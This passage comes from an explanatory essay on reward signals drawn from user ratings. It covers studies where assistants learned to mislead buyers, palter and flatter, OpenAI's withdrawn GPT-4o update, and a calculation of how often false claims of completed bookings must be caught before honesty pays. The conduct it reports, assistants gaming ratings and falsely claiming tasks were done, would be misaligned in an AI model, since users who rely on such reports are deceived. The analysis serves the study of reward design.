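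To address this, the researchers collected the rating after the customer had learned the outcome. During training, a language model simulated both the customer and what happened after his decision, for example that the television he had bought lacked 8K resolution. The simulated outcome can be imperfect as long as it doesn't depend on what the assistant told the customer. A false claim about the television then no longer improves the rating, because it can't change the outcome being rated.

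They tested both assistants on 200 people recruited online. Participants rated the conversation, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, rated it again, and decided whether to return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
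| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (buyers returning the product) | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Participants gave the two assistants practically equal immediate ratings. For the assistant trained on those ratings, a participant's immediate rating did not correlate significantly with true utility. This is good evidence that real people can miss a large difference in how well a system serves them.

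The human test doesn't include the assistant as it was before training, so the evidence that training lowered utility comes from the simulations. The researchers also gave the participants their requirement, and a rating of the service isn't a report that the task succeeded. But the setup resembles that of a caller with a task sheet, and unlike the Cambridge trials, it compares the rewards on an objective measure.

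*Machine Bullshit* (2025) examined the language that such training produces. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating. On the study's Marketplace benchmark, unverified claims, weasel words, empty rhetoric and paltering all became more common. Paltering means misleading someone with true statements, as when an assistant is asked about a television's resolution and truthfully praises its sound instead.

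### Thumbs ratings in commercial assistants

Companies have also trained assistants on feedback from real users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Users complained that it had become too flattering, and OpenAI withdrew the update. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and describes the model's replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

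In a second post in May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. According to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

OpenAI had tested the update on a small share of users before releasing it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some expert testers had found the model slightly "off", but that users' positive evaluations persuaded the company to go ahead. Those evaluations included thumbs ratings, which were also one of the training signals. Testing a system with the same kind of user feedback it was trained on is least likely to reveal faults that the training has led users to overlook. The Cambridge researchers had the same problem when they used callers' reports both to train policies and to compare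 them.

Thumbs ratings measure approval, not task success. Someone may give a thumbs up to praise for a business plan when the assistant had no task to complete. The episode shows that a reward from users can push a model towards pleasing them, but it is not direct evidence about false claims of completed work. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and recent data in the same update, and thought that each change might have contributed. Without a version that differed only in the thumbs reward, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery that reward caused.

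Meta used user feedback more deliberately in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), training a reward model to predict whether a reply would receive a "Love" reaction and combining it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. In live tests, the trained model received 28% more Love reactions. Meta also reports reward hacking, which it says requires a careful balance between the rewards. Love reactions are, if anything, a less direct measure of task success than thumbs ratings.

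### Completing the task also earns good reports

A defender of users' reports can point out that in all these failures, the users couldn't check the answer or had nothing to check. When people can tell whether a system has helped them, helping them may be the easiest way to get a good report.

The 2011 trial supports this. Training only on callers' reports may have encouraged bad habits, but the system still learned to find restaurants, meeting the recorded goal about three times as often as the random policy did.

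The corrected version of Wen and colleagues' experiment also supports it. Once the reward model could see the passage, training on its predictions of human preferences raised accuracy by 23 points. OpenAI likewise considers thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings often useful, because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong.

However, rewarding real completion doesn't prevent a system from also learning to mislead. It can book a table when the tool works and claim to have booked one when the tool fails. Both habits raise reported success, but only the first raises completion. Completion can therefore improve overall while the system makes false claims when the tool fails, which is when the user most needs to know the truth.

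### Users who come back

False claims of success might still fail in the long run, because users discover them. A diner who arrives to find no table may complain, give a bad rating next time or stop using the service. On this view, the problem is asking users for ratings too early, and a company that wants to keep its customers will eventually reward honesty.

Liang and colleagues provide the best evidence for part of this argument. Participants who had used the assistant trained on immediate ratings lowered their average rating from 3.74 to 2.65 after learning the outcome, so people do punish false claims when they find out about them. Users also corrected a system when their complaints led OpenAI to withdraw the GPT-4o update, but they complained publicly, after their ratings had helped to get the update released.

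Later discoveries can change what a system learns only if the training process connects them to the right conversation. The Cambridge reward counted each call separately. If a misled caller rang again and reported failure out of annoyance, the system would have lowered the value of its actions in the second call, even if they were good. If the caller never rang again, the discovery would have had no effect on training.

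Even an operator who traces complaints has to catch most of the false claims. Suppose a reported success earns 20 points, and the operator changes this to 0 whenever it discovers that the claim was false. If it catches a share q of false claims, such a claim still earns 20(1 − q) points on average. An honest admission of failure earns 20h, where h is the share of users who report success anyway, perhaps because the system gave them the restaurant's phone number. Leaving aside the length of the conversation, honesty earns more only if

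q > 1 − h

If 10% of users report success after an honest admission, the operator has to catch more than 90% of false claims. With a larger penalty, such as a reward of −60 for each false claim it catches, catching about 23% would be enough.

Gašić and colleagues suggested watching what callers do next, such as whether they make a reservation. This would be less intrusive than asking them, and would show whether they were interested enough to act. But a caller who wrongly believes that a pub allows children may still reserve a table there, so a reservation shows only that the caller believed the answer. The caller's behaviour on arrival would be more informative.

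None of these studies trained a system on reports from real users who came back after discovering an error. Williams and colleagues experimented with simulated conversations of up to 10 steps, but training became unstable, and the simulated users had no chance to discover errors later, such as arriving at the airport and finding that they had no ticket. In its first account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily, which would be a step towards rewarding what users think later.

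Returning users can only penalise the failures they discover, and Liang and colleagues gave no further information to participants who bought nothing. Users are more likely to discover one of the booking assistant's two main habits than the other. A traveller with a false confirmation will find out at the airport, but one whom the assistant has talked out of the trip stays at home and never learns that the booking tool had failed.
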